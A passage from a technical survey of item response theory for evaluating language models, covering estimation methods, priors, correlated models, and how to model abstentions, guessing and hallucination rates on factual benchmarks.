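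As with AA-Omniscience, the deletions hardly affect a ranking but change the percentages. A model that gets 20% of Sharma and colleagues' remaining 428 questions right got only 17% of the original 513 right. Some of the deleted questions may be slightly too hard for the best model and others impossible, but the response matrix doesn't show which are which, because their columns are identical.

The estimate of a question's discrimination can also become infinite. Take four models with abilities of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and a question with difficulty b = 0 that the two stronger models get right and the two weaker ones get wrong. With discrimination a = 1, this pattern has a probability of 26%. With a = 5 the probability is 85%, and with a = 20 it is 99.99%. The likelihood keeps rising as the curve approaches a vertical step, which could be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5.

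The 26% also means that an ordinary question, with a true discrimination of 1, would produce this perfect division about a quarter of the time. So when there are few models, a very high estimated discrimination is weak evidence that a question is good. In the fits by Sharma and colleagues, between 14% and 26% of the questions had discriminations above 5, depending on the random starting values of the search. They capped these estimates at 5. The estimated difficulties also changed with the starting values, but the same language models ranked highest each time.

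### Joint and marginal maximum likelihood

Joint maximum likelihood, which Sharma and colleagues used, estimates all the abilities and item parameters together. It needs no assumption about how ability is distributed, but it can be biased when there are few models or few items.

The earlier example of two language models one unit apart under the Rasch model shows why. The stronger model is right on 73% of the questions that only one of them answers correctly. Joint estimation places each of those questions exactly halfway between the two models, because their estimated chances of success must add up to one, the number of correct answers observed. For the stronger model to have a 73% chance on a question at the midpoint, the estimated gap must be two units, twice the true one. Adding more questions doesn't reduce this error, but adding models does. With M models, the estimated gaps are too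 large by a factor of roughly M/(M − 1), which is an excess of about 4% for 29 models.

Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, rejected joint estimation because of the reverse problem. Each additional language model adds another unknown ability, so the item estimates never converge to the correct values. With 14,042 questions per model, the resulting bias would have been tiny.

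Marginal maximum likelihood removes the abilities from the search. It assumes that the models are random draws from a population with a known distribution of ability, usually the standard normal distribution φ(θ), and averages the probability of each model's row over that distribution:

P(row) = ∫ P(row | θ) φ(θ) dθ

Only the item parameters are left to estimate, usually with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. The algorithm starts with a guess at these parameters. It then calculates how plausible each possible ability is for each language model, given that model's answers, and uses those plausibilities as weights to improve the item parameters. It repeats these two steps until the values stop changing. The tester then holds the item parameters fixed and estimates each model's ability from its answers.

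The assumed distribution is a weak point because a leaderboard may contain a cluster of small open models and another of large commercial ones, with few in between. The computation can also fail to converge, even with many models. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework* applied mirt, a standard EM program, to 2,211 language models on six benchmarks. The program converged on the two smallest benchmarks, which had 541 and 756 questions, but not on the other four.

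### Sampling, variational inference and neural networks

Bayesian methods combine the likelihood with a prior, a distribution that describes which parameter values are plausible before anyone sees the answers. They produce a posterior distribution for each parameter, which shows the parameter's most plausible value and how uncertain that value is.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws thousands of sets of parameter values from the posterior distribution, so more plausible values appear more often. It shows the uncertainty in detail, but Truong and colleagues point out that it takes a lot of computation. Variational inference is faster because it assumes that the posterior has a simple shape, such as a normal curve for each parameter, and fits that shape to the true posterior as closely as possible. Paquin and Jain used it to fit about 14 million answers. However, it can be less accurate.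 In simulations for *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework*, a variational program called py-irt did substantially worse than the alternatives.

Zhou and colleagues used neural networks instead. In their method, PSN-IRT, one network converts a language model's identifier into an ability, and another converts a question's identifier into the four parameters of the 4PL. The 4PL formula uses these numbers to calculate the probability of a correct answer, and training adjusts both networks to predict the observed answers. PSN-IRT predicted 80% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 72% for a 4PL fitted by maximum likelihood. When they split the test data in two, PSN-IRT ranked the 12 models identically on both halves.

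The ranking result shows only a small advantage for PSN-IRT. Maximum likelihood and MCMC each scored 0.97 on the same measure, which with 12 models means that one pair out of 66 changed places. PSN-IRT also doesn't solve the shortage of models. The identifiers are arbitrary labels with no information about a question's content, so the second network still has to estimate four parameters from at most 12 right-or-wrong answers. Twelve such answers can form only 4,096 patterns, so many of the 41,871 questions must have the same pattern as another question. The better predictions are useful, but they don't show that the individual parameter estimates are right.

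PSN-IRT originally gave no margins of error. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, added them by approximating the posterior around the trained network's final layers, and found that only 2 of the 66 pairs of models could be ranked with more than 95% confidence. That count is probably too low, because the 12 models ranged from Gemma-2B to DeepSeek-V3 and the analysis covered 29,309 questions, enough to bring the standard error of a model's accuracy below 0.3 percentage points. Mandujano Reyes checked how well the method predicted individual answers, which doesn't show that its intervals for ability have the right width. Intervals from a neural estimator should be tested directly, for example on simulated models whose abilities are known.

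### A comparison on simulated benchmarks

Comparing the accuracy of estimation methods requires knowing the true parameters, which are unknown for real benchmarks. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) therefore simulated benchmarks in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and generated artificial response matrices under three common IRT models. They then tried to recover the known parameters and abilities using marginal maximum likelihood, MCMC, variational inference and a neural estimator of the PSN-IRT type. Across 18,000 conditions, they compared how well each method scaled and how reliable its rankings, performance predictions and estimates of item characteristics were.

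Marginal maximum likelihood and MCMC could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The newer methods could handle them, but gave unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few language models or when ability wasn't normally distributed. Many real benchmarks have too many questions for marginal maximum likelihood or MCMC and too few models for the newer methods to be reliable.

Jiang and colleagues also generated the simulated answers from IRT models, so the formulas were correct by construction. Real answers can depart from the formulas, so a method that fails on simulated answers is unlikely to do better on real ones.

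### What priors repair

A prior prevents the runaway estimates by giving extreme values low probability. Paquin and Jain's prior for discrimination is the positive half of a standard normal curve. In the four-model example above, it lowers the estimate from infinity to about 0.96. With so few answers, that estimate depends mostly on the prior. With 1,000 models per question, as in Paquin and Jain's data, the answers affect the estimate more than the prior does.

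Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, measured how much difference priors make. They tested 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks and kept 5,067 of the 5,255 items. Here a "correct" answer is the response the benchmark rewards, which on AdvBench and HarmBench is refusing a harmful request. They split the models at random into two halves, fitted the 2PL to each half separately, and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. Then they checked how discriminating the same items were in the second half.

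Without priors, the top 25 items kept an average of only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench over ten random splits. Some of these items really separate models, but others had high estimates in the first half by chance, so average discrimination fell in the second half. With a prior on discrimination and another on the intercept (which combines difficulty and discrimination), the items kept 68% on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench.

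A prior strong enough to force all discriminations to be equal would give 100% retention, so high retention alone wouldn't prove that the priors had improved the estimates. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their priors left most of the distribution unchanged, so the priors seem to have corrected mainly the extremes. Even so, the items with the highest estimated discrimination lost between a quarter and a third of it. A tester who selects questions for a short test by their estimated discrimination should expect them to perform worse on new models.

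Limits on the parameters can have a similar effect. Land and Bikel kept discriminations between 1/15 and 15 and difficulties between −2 and 2. They also estimated the parameters in two stages. They first estimated the abilities of their 114 models using a single shared discrimination for each group of questions, then held the abilities fixed and fitted each question separately. This reduces the effect of a few badly estimated questions on the abilities, but each question's parameters are still estimated from only 114 answers.

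### Related models and repeated runs

Standard errors normally assume that the respondents are independent. Language models often aren't, because developers release several sizes and versions of the same model, and other people fine-tune these models and publish the results. Paquin and Jain found that their 1,000 leaderboard entries contained 869 distinct sets of weights and only 50 combinations of model family and size. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included 36 Qwen models in their roster.

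If 100 models consisted of 25 groups of four, and the models in each group gave identical answers, the calculated standard errors would be half as large as they should be. Related models also distort the estimates themselves, because a question that one large family answers correctly will look easier than it is for the other models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random. A vision model and the text model it was apparently based on agreed 97% of the time. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, sharing a developer or an architecture each raised agreement by about seven percentage points. Some agreement must come from the questions, since unrelated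 models also tend to choose a plausible wrong option. Kim and colleagues also found more agreement among accurate models, even after accounting for developer and architecture, so choosing models from different companies doesn't make their errors fully independent.

In a split-half test, Paquin and Jain fitted two random halves of 500 models each and obtained difficulties that correlated at 0.992. Relatives of the same models were probably in both halves, so the result shows that difficulties are stable within this population but is weaker evidence that they would hold for a new model family. The retention figures for the safety benchmarks have the same limitation.

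Running one language model many times doesn't make up for having few models. Repeated runs give a better estimate of that model's chance of answering correctly, but they all use the same weights. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that counting repeated completions as separate participants inflates the sample size and makes confidence intervals too narrow. Some studies do count this way, including *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026), which treats each run of a model as a separate respondent.

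Running each model several times on the same question helps more when its answers vary between runs. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models disagreed with their own earlier answers on a median of 2.8% of items on one benchmark and 25% on TruthfulQA, where small differences in wording could change the automatic grade. Suppose 30 independent models take a question that half of all models would get right. With one run each, the standard error of the share correct is 9.1 percentage points. Unlimited runs would reduce it to 8.9 points if the self-disagreement rate were 2.8%, and to 6.5 points if it were 25%. The remaining error comes from having only 30 models. Testers who use repeated runs can fit the share of correct runs directly, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* does with fractional-response IRT.

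To reduce the dependence, Land and Bikel selected their models so that no two had right and wrong answers that correlated at 0.8 or more. This rule is easy to apply and catches copies published under different names. But it is crude, because the answers of two unrelated models of similar ability also correlate when a benchmark mixes very easy and very hard questions. Subtracting the fitted IRT model's predicted probability of a correct answer from each result, then correlating the remainders, would better separate shared ancestry from shared ability.

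### Choosing a model and reporting its uncertainty

With a few dozen language models, the Rasch model is the sensible default because it estimates only one parameter per question, and the table above shows that such a small sample determines a second one poorly. With around 200, the evidence is less clear. Truong and colleagues found that the 2PL and 3PL predicted held-out answers no better than the Rasch model, probably because 172 language models were too few. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the 2PL fit better than the Rasch model on all eight benchmarks in likelihood-ratio tests, which check whether extra parameters improve the fit by more than chance would. But those tests are designed for many respondents per parameter, and their data had more items than language models. The Rasch model did better on seven of the eight under the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises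 extra parameters more heavily. A tester can choose between the Rasch model and the 2PL or 3PL by comparing how well they predict the answers of language model families left out of the fit.

The 2PL needs priors at these sample sizes, and the tester should publish them and show how the results change under weaker and stronger ones. The tester should have a specific reason to use the 3PL or 4PL, such as multiple-choice guessing. For the safety benchmarks, the 4PL sometimes had a lower likelihood than the 3PL. The 4PL includes the 3PL as a special case, so its maximum likelihood can't be lower, and the search must have missed the best values for the 4PL.

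Refitting takes much less computing time than collecting answers. For *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, collecting 568,900 graded answers took about 280 hours on graphics processors, while 159 separate IRT fits took less than one hour on an ordinary processor. There is therefore little reason to publish only one fit from one starting point. The most informative check is to resample whole families of models, refit each time, and report how much the abilities, ranks and item parameters vary. For a ranking, this gives the share of refits in which one model beats another. A report should also give the number of models, the number of families, and how many questions the tester deleted because every model got them right and how many because every model got them wrong.

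## Modelling wrong answers and abstentions separately

The IRT models described so far have two outcomes, right and wrong, but factual benchmarks record three, because a language model can also abstain. Analysts usually count abstentions as wrong. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, for example, each cell of the response matrix shows only whether the model answered correctly.

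Scoring abstentions as wrong answers hides how often a model makes false statements. *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests what models know about entities in a database of linked facts, found that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave an accurate response 38.8% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B hallucinated in 30.0% of cases and abstained in 31.2%, while Gemma-2-9B hallucinated in 58.7% and abstained in 2.5%. Because the two models have the same total of right answers, the Rasch model gives them the same ability, even though Gemma-2-9B hallucinated almost twice as often.

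### Leaving abstentions out

An analyst can instead treat abstentions as missing data and estimate ability from the answered questions alone. This doesn't bias the estimate if a model's abstentions are unrelated to whether it would have answered correctly, but models tend to skip questions they don't know the answer to. Suppose two models take 100 equally difficult questions and each knows 50 of the answers. The first answers every question and gets 50 wrong. The second abstains on 40 of the questions it doesn't know and gets the remaining 10 wrong. Excluding abstentions, the second model gets 50 of 60 questions right, or 83%, while the first gets 50%. The second model's estimated ability is therefore 1.6 units higher on the Rasch scale, although both models know the same number of answers.

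Psychometricians have argued for decades about which treatment is worse. Lord (1973) held in *Estimation of Latent Ability and Item Parameters When There Are Omitted Responses* that omitted items "cannot properly be treated as wrong". Robitzsch (2021) replies in *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data* that the simulations behind this advice assume that whether a person omits a question doesn't depend on whether they would have answered it correctly. He finds this assumption implausible.

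In his own simulation, 1,500 artificial respondents took 20 questions and left 10% of them blank. When respondents skipped only questions they would have got wrong, dropping the blanks overstated average ability by 0.16 standard deviations, while scoring them as wrong estimated it correctly. When omissions depended only on a person's general tendency to respond, scoring them as wrong understated average ability by 0.14 standard deviations. Either treatment can therefore bias the estimate, depending on why people leave questions blank.

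Robitzsch also analysed the mathematics test from PISA 2018, an international study of school pupils, in 45 countries. In most of them, scoring blanks as wrong fitted the data better than a model in which omission depends only on a general tendency to respond. On questions that required a written answer, omission depended much more on whether the pupil would have been right than it did on multiple-choice questions. Short-answer factual questions are more like the written items, which favours scoring abstentions as wrong. But the right treatment can vary even within one test. *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses* (2014) found that ability clearly affected the chance of responding to a set of mostly mathematical items, but had little effect in the logic and verbal sections.

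Robitzsch also objects that dropping blanks would let countries manipulate their results. The objection applies even more to language models, because a developer could raise a model's estimated ability by adding a line to the prompt telling it to answer only when certain.

### Three outcomes and a single ability

A better approach is to model all three outcomes. Bock (1972), in *Estimating item parameters and latent ability when responses are scored*, introduced the nominal response model, which gives each possible response k to an item its own slope a_k and intercept c_k:

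P(response k) = exp(a_k θ + c_k) / Σ_h exp(a_h θ + c_h)

The sum is over all possible responses. Bock designed the model for multiple-choice items, where people with partial knowledge may tend to choose one wrong option and people with none another. On 20 vocabulary items, taking into account which wrong answer each person chose made ability estimates substantially more precise for people below the median but made little difference for those above it.

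For a factual benchmark, the responses could simply be correct, wrong and abstained. The model then needs only one ability per respondent, but this is also its weakness. The ratio of wrong answers to abstentions on a given question is

P(wrong) / P(abstained) = exp((a_wrong − a_abstained)θ + c_wrong − c_abstained)

Under Bock's model, two language models with the same ability θ must have the same expected ratio of wrong answers to abstentions on every question. In KGHaluBench, Llama-3.1-8B gave about one hallucinated response per abstention and Gemma-2-9B gave 23, although they were right equally often. Different values of θ could account for the different ratios, but would then make the equal accuracy hard to explain.

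### A separate trait for abstaining

Lord later proposed a model for multiple-choice tests in which people differ in their willingness to guess. Kreitchmann, Abad and Ponsoda (2018), in *A Two-Dimensional Multiple-Choice Model Accounting for Omissions*, set out its formulas. With probability R(θ), a person has no preference among the K options. That person then omits the question with probability w or picks an option at random. Anyone who does have a preference is right with probability P*(θ). This gives

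P(correct) = P*(1 − R) + R(1 − w)/K

P(wrong) = (1 − P*)(1 − R) + R(1 − w)(1 − 1/K)

P(omitted) = R·w

Kreitchmann and colleagues combined this idea with Bock's. In their model, a person either believes that a particular option is right or is in a "don't know" state, and Bock's formula gives the probability T of each of these states. A second trait ξ, the propensity to omit, determines what happens in the "don't know" state:

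P(omitted) = T(don't know)·σ(ξ)

P(option k) = T(believes k) + T(don't know)·(1 − σ(ξ))·d_k

Here d_k is the chance that someone who guesses picks option k. A person can answer wrongly because of a bad guess or a mistaken belief, and only the guesses depend on ξ. A language model that has learned a popular misconception would also answer wrongly, however cautious it was.

On an international mathematics and physics test, this model fitted better than a 3PL that scored omissions as wrong. Its ability estimates also explained 2 to 4 percentage points more of the variation in pupils' scores on written questions. The propensity to omit was harder to estimate, especially for able people, who are seldom in the "don't know" state. Strong language models are seldom in that state either, but the length of AI benchmarks helps. A model that gets 79% of 3,000 questions right still has 630 that it either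 answered wrongly or abstained from.

Another family of models splits each response into two steps. De Boeck and Partchev (2012), in *IRTrees*, describe a tree whose first branch is whether the respondent answers and whose second is whether the answer is right. Each branch has its own trait and its own item parameter:

P(abstained) = 1 − σ(θ₁ + β₁)

P(wrong) = σ(θ₁ + β₁)·(1 − σ(θ₂ + β₂))

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ + β₁)·σ(θ₂ + β₂)

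The trait θ₁ is the tendency to answer and θ₂ is the ability to answer correctly, while β₁ and β₂ describe how readily models answer the item and how easy it is to answer correctly. The analyst also estimates the correlation between the two traits. Standard regression software can fit the tree if all items have equal discrimination, which is the sensible default with few models.

The tree has a drawback for factual questions. Once the two traits are fixed, whether a model answers a question has no connection with whether it would have been right. Kreitchmann and colleagues object that this contradicts the usual reason for omitting a question, which is that one will probably get it wrong. The Mislevy–Wu model, which Robitzsch favours, removes the restriction. Let x be 1 if the respondent's answer would be right and 0 if it would be wrong. Then

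P(answers) = σ(ξ − β − δx)

In this formula, ξ is the tendency to respond. When δ = 0, the model is equivalent to the tree. When δ is strongly negative, such as −10, respondents nearly always answer when they would be right, so almost every omission replaces a wrong answer.

### A minimal model of knowledge and guessing

A simpler version of these models shows when a hallucination rate can be independent of the question mix. Suppose that a language model knows the answer to a question with probability p = σ(θ − b), as in the Rasch model. It gives the answer if it knows it. Otherwise, it guesses with probability g and abstains with probability 1 − g. A guess is right with probability r.

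| Outcome | Guesses never right | Guesses right with probability r |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | p | p + (1 − p)gr |
| Wrong | (1 − p)g | (1 − p)g(1 − r) |
| Abstained | (1 − p)(1 − g) | (1 − p)(1 − g) |

When guesses are never right, the share of wrong answers among non-correct responses is (1 − p)g / (1 − p) = g. The chance of knowing the answer cancels, so the share is the same whatever the mix of easy and hard questions. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate, apart from its treatment of partially correct answers. Wrong answers as a share of all questions, or of attempted answers, do depend on p. If a model with g = 0.4 knows 80% of the answers on one test and 30% on another, its error rate over all questions rises from 8% to 28%, and the share of its attempted answers that are wrong rises from 9% to 48%.

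Lucky guesses move some responses from wrong to correct. The ratio becomes

(1 − p)g(1 − r) / [(1 − p)g(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − g)] = g(1 − r) / (1 − gr)

The chance of knowing the answer still cancels out of the ratio. With g = 0.4, the ratio is 39% if r, the chance that a guess is right, is one in twenty, and 33% if it is one in four. The ratio is therefore close to g on a benchmark of dates and names, but underestimates g on a multiple-choice test. If r varies between questions, because some have only two or three plausible answers, the mix of questions affects the ratio again, but only slightly when lucky guesses are rare.

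Without lucky guesses, this model is the Mislevy–Wu model with a strongly negative δ and the same β for every question, so g = σ(ξ − β). The role of lucky guesses also helps explain the disagreement between Lord and Robitzsch. If guesses are never right, scoring abstentions as wrong leaves the chance of a correct answer at p, and the Rasch model recovers the true ability. On a four-option test, a language model that always guesses when it doesn't know the answer has a floor of 25%, while one that always abstains has a floor of zero, so the same scoring makes the one that abstains look less able than it is.

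Dropping the abstentions changes the estimate in a way that is hard to detect. Among answered questions, again without lucky guesses, the log-odds of being right are

ln(p / ((1 − p)g)) = θ − b − ln g

This is a Rasch model with the ability raised by −ln g. It would pass any test of fit, but a language model with g = 0.2 would get an ability estimate 1.6 units too high, as in the example of the two models that each knew 50 answers. The second branch of the tree model has the same problem. It uses only the answered questions, so its θ₂ combines how much a language model knows with how cautious it is.

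### If guessing depends on difficulty

All of this assumes that g is the same for easy and hard questions. If it isn't, the hallucination rate is an average of g over the questions the model doesn't know, and that average changes with the mix of easy and hard questions. Suppose a model knows 90% of easy answers and 20% of hard ones, and guesses on 60% of the easy questions it doesn't know but only 20% of the hard ones. On a test with 90% easy questions, its error rate is 7% and its hallucination rate is 41%. On a test with 20% easy questions, its error rate doubles to 14%, but its hallucination rate falls to 21%.

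A direct test would compare wrong answers and abstentions at each level of difficulty, but benchmark reports usually publish only totals. The indirect evidence is mostly against a constant g. The models Fan and colleagues tested abstained more on invented works than on obscure real ones, although they presumably knew the answers to few questions of either kind. Models seem more likely to guess about a name they have seen a few times than about one they have never seen. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) also report in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* that offering an "Unknown" option causes more abstention on harder problems. Their problems tested logic, so the result may not carry over to facts.

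If g does fall with difficulty, strong models get an advantage even when all models take the same test. The questions a strong model can't answer correctly are harder on average than those a weak model can't, so the strong model would abstain on a larger share of them and have a lower hallucination rate, even if the two were equally likely to abstain on any question neither could answer.

### Confidence and abstention

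The minimal model also assumes that a model never abstains when it knows the answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) provides data that can test this. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues turned short factual questions from SimpleQA into multiple-choice items with four options. GPT-4o, now an old model, answered 1,000 of these items twice, once with only the four options and once with abstention as a fifth.

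GPT-4o got 63.7% of questions right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%. Allowing abstention reduced correct answers by 33.7 percentage points and wrong answers by 22.9. If GPT-4o would otherwise have given the same answers, about 60% of its abstentions replaced a correct one. Random guesses among four options would have been right only 25% of the time. Even allowing for wrong options that were easy to rule out, such as "Golden Gate" as the winner of an engineering award, GPT-4o must often have abstained when it had at least partial knowledge. The prompt encouraged abstention by falsely warning that some questions might have no correct option.

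Kumaran and colleagues then tried to predict the abstentions. They measured confidence as the probability GPT-4o assigned to its chosen option in the first round, which they calibrated on separate questions. They measured difficulty by how often GPT-4o answered the question correctly over 20 runs with the options shuffled. Confidence predicted abstention far better than difficulty did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, and each 10-point increase in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points.

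Once the regression included confidence, the effect of difficulty was only marginal (p = 0.053). This doesn't support a constant g. If a hard question lowers a model's confidence and low confidence makes it abstain, g still falls with difficulty. The regression also covered all the questions, whereas g concerns only those GPT-4o didn't know.

To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers changed the internal activations of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They calculated the average difference between its activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted this difference while the model answered new ones. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions at the strongest low-confidence setting and 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. The model therefore answered about 20% of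 all questions correctly at the first setting and 50% at the second. Scoring abstentions as wrong would make it appear much more able at the second setting, although it had learned no new facts.

### Abstention as a response to the prompt

Small changes in wording can have effects of similar size. Ling and colleagues gave three recent models true-or-false logic problems, all with definite answers, then repeated them with "Unknown" as an additional option. Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. Adding an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" instead of "Unknown" had almost the same effect. The extra option made little difference on four-option multiple-choice questions.

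When the researchers removed the option to abstain, the models correctly answered about 66% of the problems they had abstained on. The researchers conclude that the models could solve problems they had declined. This is true of some of the problems, but guessing alone would get 50% right. A model that could solve about a third of the problems and guessed on the rest would score about 66%, so much of the abstention may have reflected real uncertainty.

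Given these results, g is a property of a model together with its prompt. The same holds for ability if the analyst counts abstentions as wrong. AA-Omniscience, for example, tells models to answer only if they are confident, so its hallucination rates may not apply to a chatbot without that instruction.

The grader also affects the estimate. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, identified abstentions both with a language-model grader and with a simple rule that checked the first sentence for an abstaining phrase. For one model, the language-model grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions and the rule counted 1%.

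### The argument that grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because developers optimise them for benchmarks, most of which reward guessing. A typical benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess can't lower the score and might raise it. If two models are identical except that one abstains when unsure and the other always guesses, the one that guesses gets the higher score. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding a few hallucination tests won't be enough, and that the main benchmarks must stop penalising abstention.

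In the minimal model, the reward for guessing depends on r. Suppose a model doesn't know 40% of the answers on a multiple-choice test. If it switches from always abstaining on those questions to always guessing, and one guess in four is right, its accuracy rises by 10 points and its error rate by 30. On a short-answer test where only one guess in twenty is right, its accuracy rises by 2 points and its error rate by 38. The incentive to guess is therefore much stronger on multiple-choice tests, though even a 2-point gain can change a leaderboard.

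With a penalty of λ points for each wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only when its chance of success is above λ/(1 + λ). AA-Omniscience's net score has λ = 1, so a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With λ = 3, the threshold is 75%. Replacing accuracy with an ability estimate doesn't remove the incentive to guess if the response matrix counts abstentions as wrong, because a lucky guess still raises the estimate.

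*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that have no definite answer, for example because key information is missing, and its results fit the argument. Models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than their counterparts without this training. In one series of checkpoints, abstention got worse at the training stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. However, these are older models, and recognising that a question has no answer is a different skill from recognising that one doesn't know the answer.

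Other work questions how much the argument can explain. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both a lack of knowledge and an incentive to guess as causes, but don't separate them empirically. It tries to separate them by comparing questions about obscure but real works with unanswerable ones. A model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but the honest response to each is different. The paper presents this as a complement to the theory, not a correction. Ling and colleagues' results suggest that training may teach models to imitate the form of an abstention without connecting it to what they know, so models could abstain more often without getting better at choosing when to abstain.

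### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues propose telling models the scoring rule, including how confident they need to be before answering. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tried this on four frontier models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the later version of their argument. According to Moon, all four abstained more as the confidence threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they would have scored higher by abstaining on everything.

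Moon tested 12 open checkpoints with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. The stated scoring rule gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for an abstention, so a model should have answered only if its chance of being right was above t. At t = 0.75, the checkpoints abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that instruction and by 5.5 points without it.

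The models withheld many correct answers this way. When told never to abstain, the checkpoints got between 35% and 61% of the questions right. With the extra line and t = 0.5, they answered only 7% of the questions and got 82% of those right, or roughly 6% of all questions. A threshold applied outside the model worked better at this setting. Moon asked each checkpoint whether its own answer was correct, converted the response into a probability using questions with known answers, and kept only the answers above 50%. This left answers to 46% of the questions, of which 71% were correct. The method was less dependable when the conversion came from a different dataset. With a conversion calibrated on general trivia and a 75% threshold, it did worse than abstaining on everything when tested on PopQA, whose questions range from popular to obscure subjects.

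Moon's experiments show that small open models don't follow a scoring rule in the prompt. This result doesn't refute the claim that training on better-graded benchmarks would reduce guessing, since the models saw the rule only after training. Moon did train one model to follow stated thresholds, with mixed results. An instruction to keep replies to a few words raised the share of questions that model answered at t = 0.75 from 1% to more than 90%. Like Moon's prompt-only experiments, *I-CALM* (2026) states rewards in the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. According to Moon's summary, it found that models respond much more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors.

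### Fitting an abstention trait to a factual benchmark

No one seems to have published an IRT model with a separate abstention trait fitted to a factual benchmark for language models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* discusses Bock's model, but its own extension covers probabilities of a correct answer, not abstentions. Kumaran and colleagues model abstention in detail, but for one language model at a time and without placing models and questions on a common scale.

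A tester could easily collect the necessary data by giving every model each question twice, once with permission to abstain and once without, as Kumaran and colleagues did. The forced answers would show whether a model tends to be right on the questions it skips, so the tester could estimate δ in the Mislevy–Wu model instead of assuming a value. The tester would have to use the same prompts and the same definition of an abstention for every model.

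Testing whether g is constant wouldn't require a second run. The tester could sort the questions by difficulty, using estimates from other models, and divide wrong answers by non-correct responses in each group. A model with 40% correct on a 3,000-question benchmark has 1,800 non-correct responses. With these split into five equal groups, each group's rate would have a standard error of under 3 percentage points. That is small enough to detect the kind of variation in g that would make the hallucination rate depend on the mix of easy and hard questions. Estimating a separate guessing rate for every question is much harder. With 30 models, a question that 80% of them get right leaves only six non-correct responses to estimate it from.

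## Whether factual reliability is one ability

A single ability estimate puts language models in the same order on every question, but two models can change places as the questions get harder. Let A be the model from the earlier example of the question mix, and compare it with a new model B:

| Model | Error rate, easy | Error rate, hard | 90% easy, 10% hard | 20% easy, 80% hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
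| A | 5% | 60% | 10.5% | 49% |
| B | 10% | 50% | 14% | 42% |

A has the lower error rate on the easier test and B on the harder one. They would tie on a test where two-thirds of the questions are easy.

None of the item response models described so far can reproduce this pattern, because in all of them a more able language model has a higher chance of success on every question. If every response that isn't wrong counts as a success, A's log-odds of success are 0.75 higher than B's on easy questions and 0.41 lower on hard ones. A single ability could fit these results only if some questions had negative discrimination, meaning that more able language models do worse on them.

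A Rasch fit would still produce two ability estimates. Since these depend only on the total scores, A would rank first on the easier test and B on the harder one. The ranking would depend on the test, which is the problem IRT was supposed to solve.

Small tests can show a reversal by chance. Each of the two gaps is only about 1.4 standard errors with 100 easy and 100 hard questions, but more than four standard errors with 1,000 of each.

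Even a real reversal in error rates can occur when there is only one kind of knowledge. The minimal model of knowledge and guessing assumes that guesses are never right. If A always guesses when it doesn't know the answer, its error rates imply that it knows 95% of the easy answers and 40% of the hard ones. If B guesses on 58.5% of the questions it can't answer and abstains on the rest, its error rates imply that it knows 83% of the easy answers and 15% of the hard ones. B's knowledge is 1.37 units below A's on both kinds of question, as the Rasch model requires. B makes fewer errors on hard questions only because it abstains more. A tester should therefore model abstention separately before concluding that factual knowledge has several dimensions.

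### Several abilities in one formula

Multidimensional item response theory (MIRT) gives each language model several abilities, θ₁ to θ_K, and gives each question a separate discrimination for each ability:

P(success) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + a_Kθ_K + d)

Here d is the question's easiness. Two abilities are enough to fit models A and B. Suppose the easy questions depend only on θ₁, with d = 2.20, the hard ones depend only on θ₂, with d = −0.41, and the discriminations are 1. If A has θ₁ = 0.75 and θ₂ = 0, its chances of success are 95% on the easy questions and 40% on the hard ones. If B has θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 0.41, its chances are 90% and 50%.

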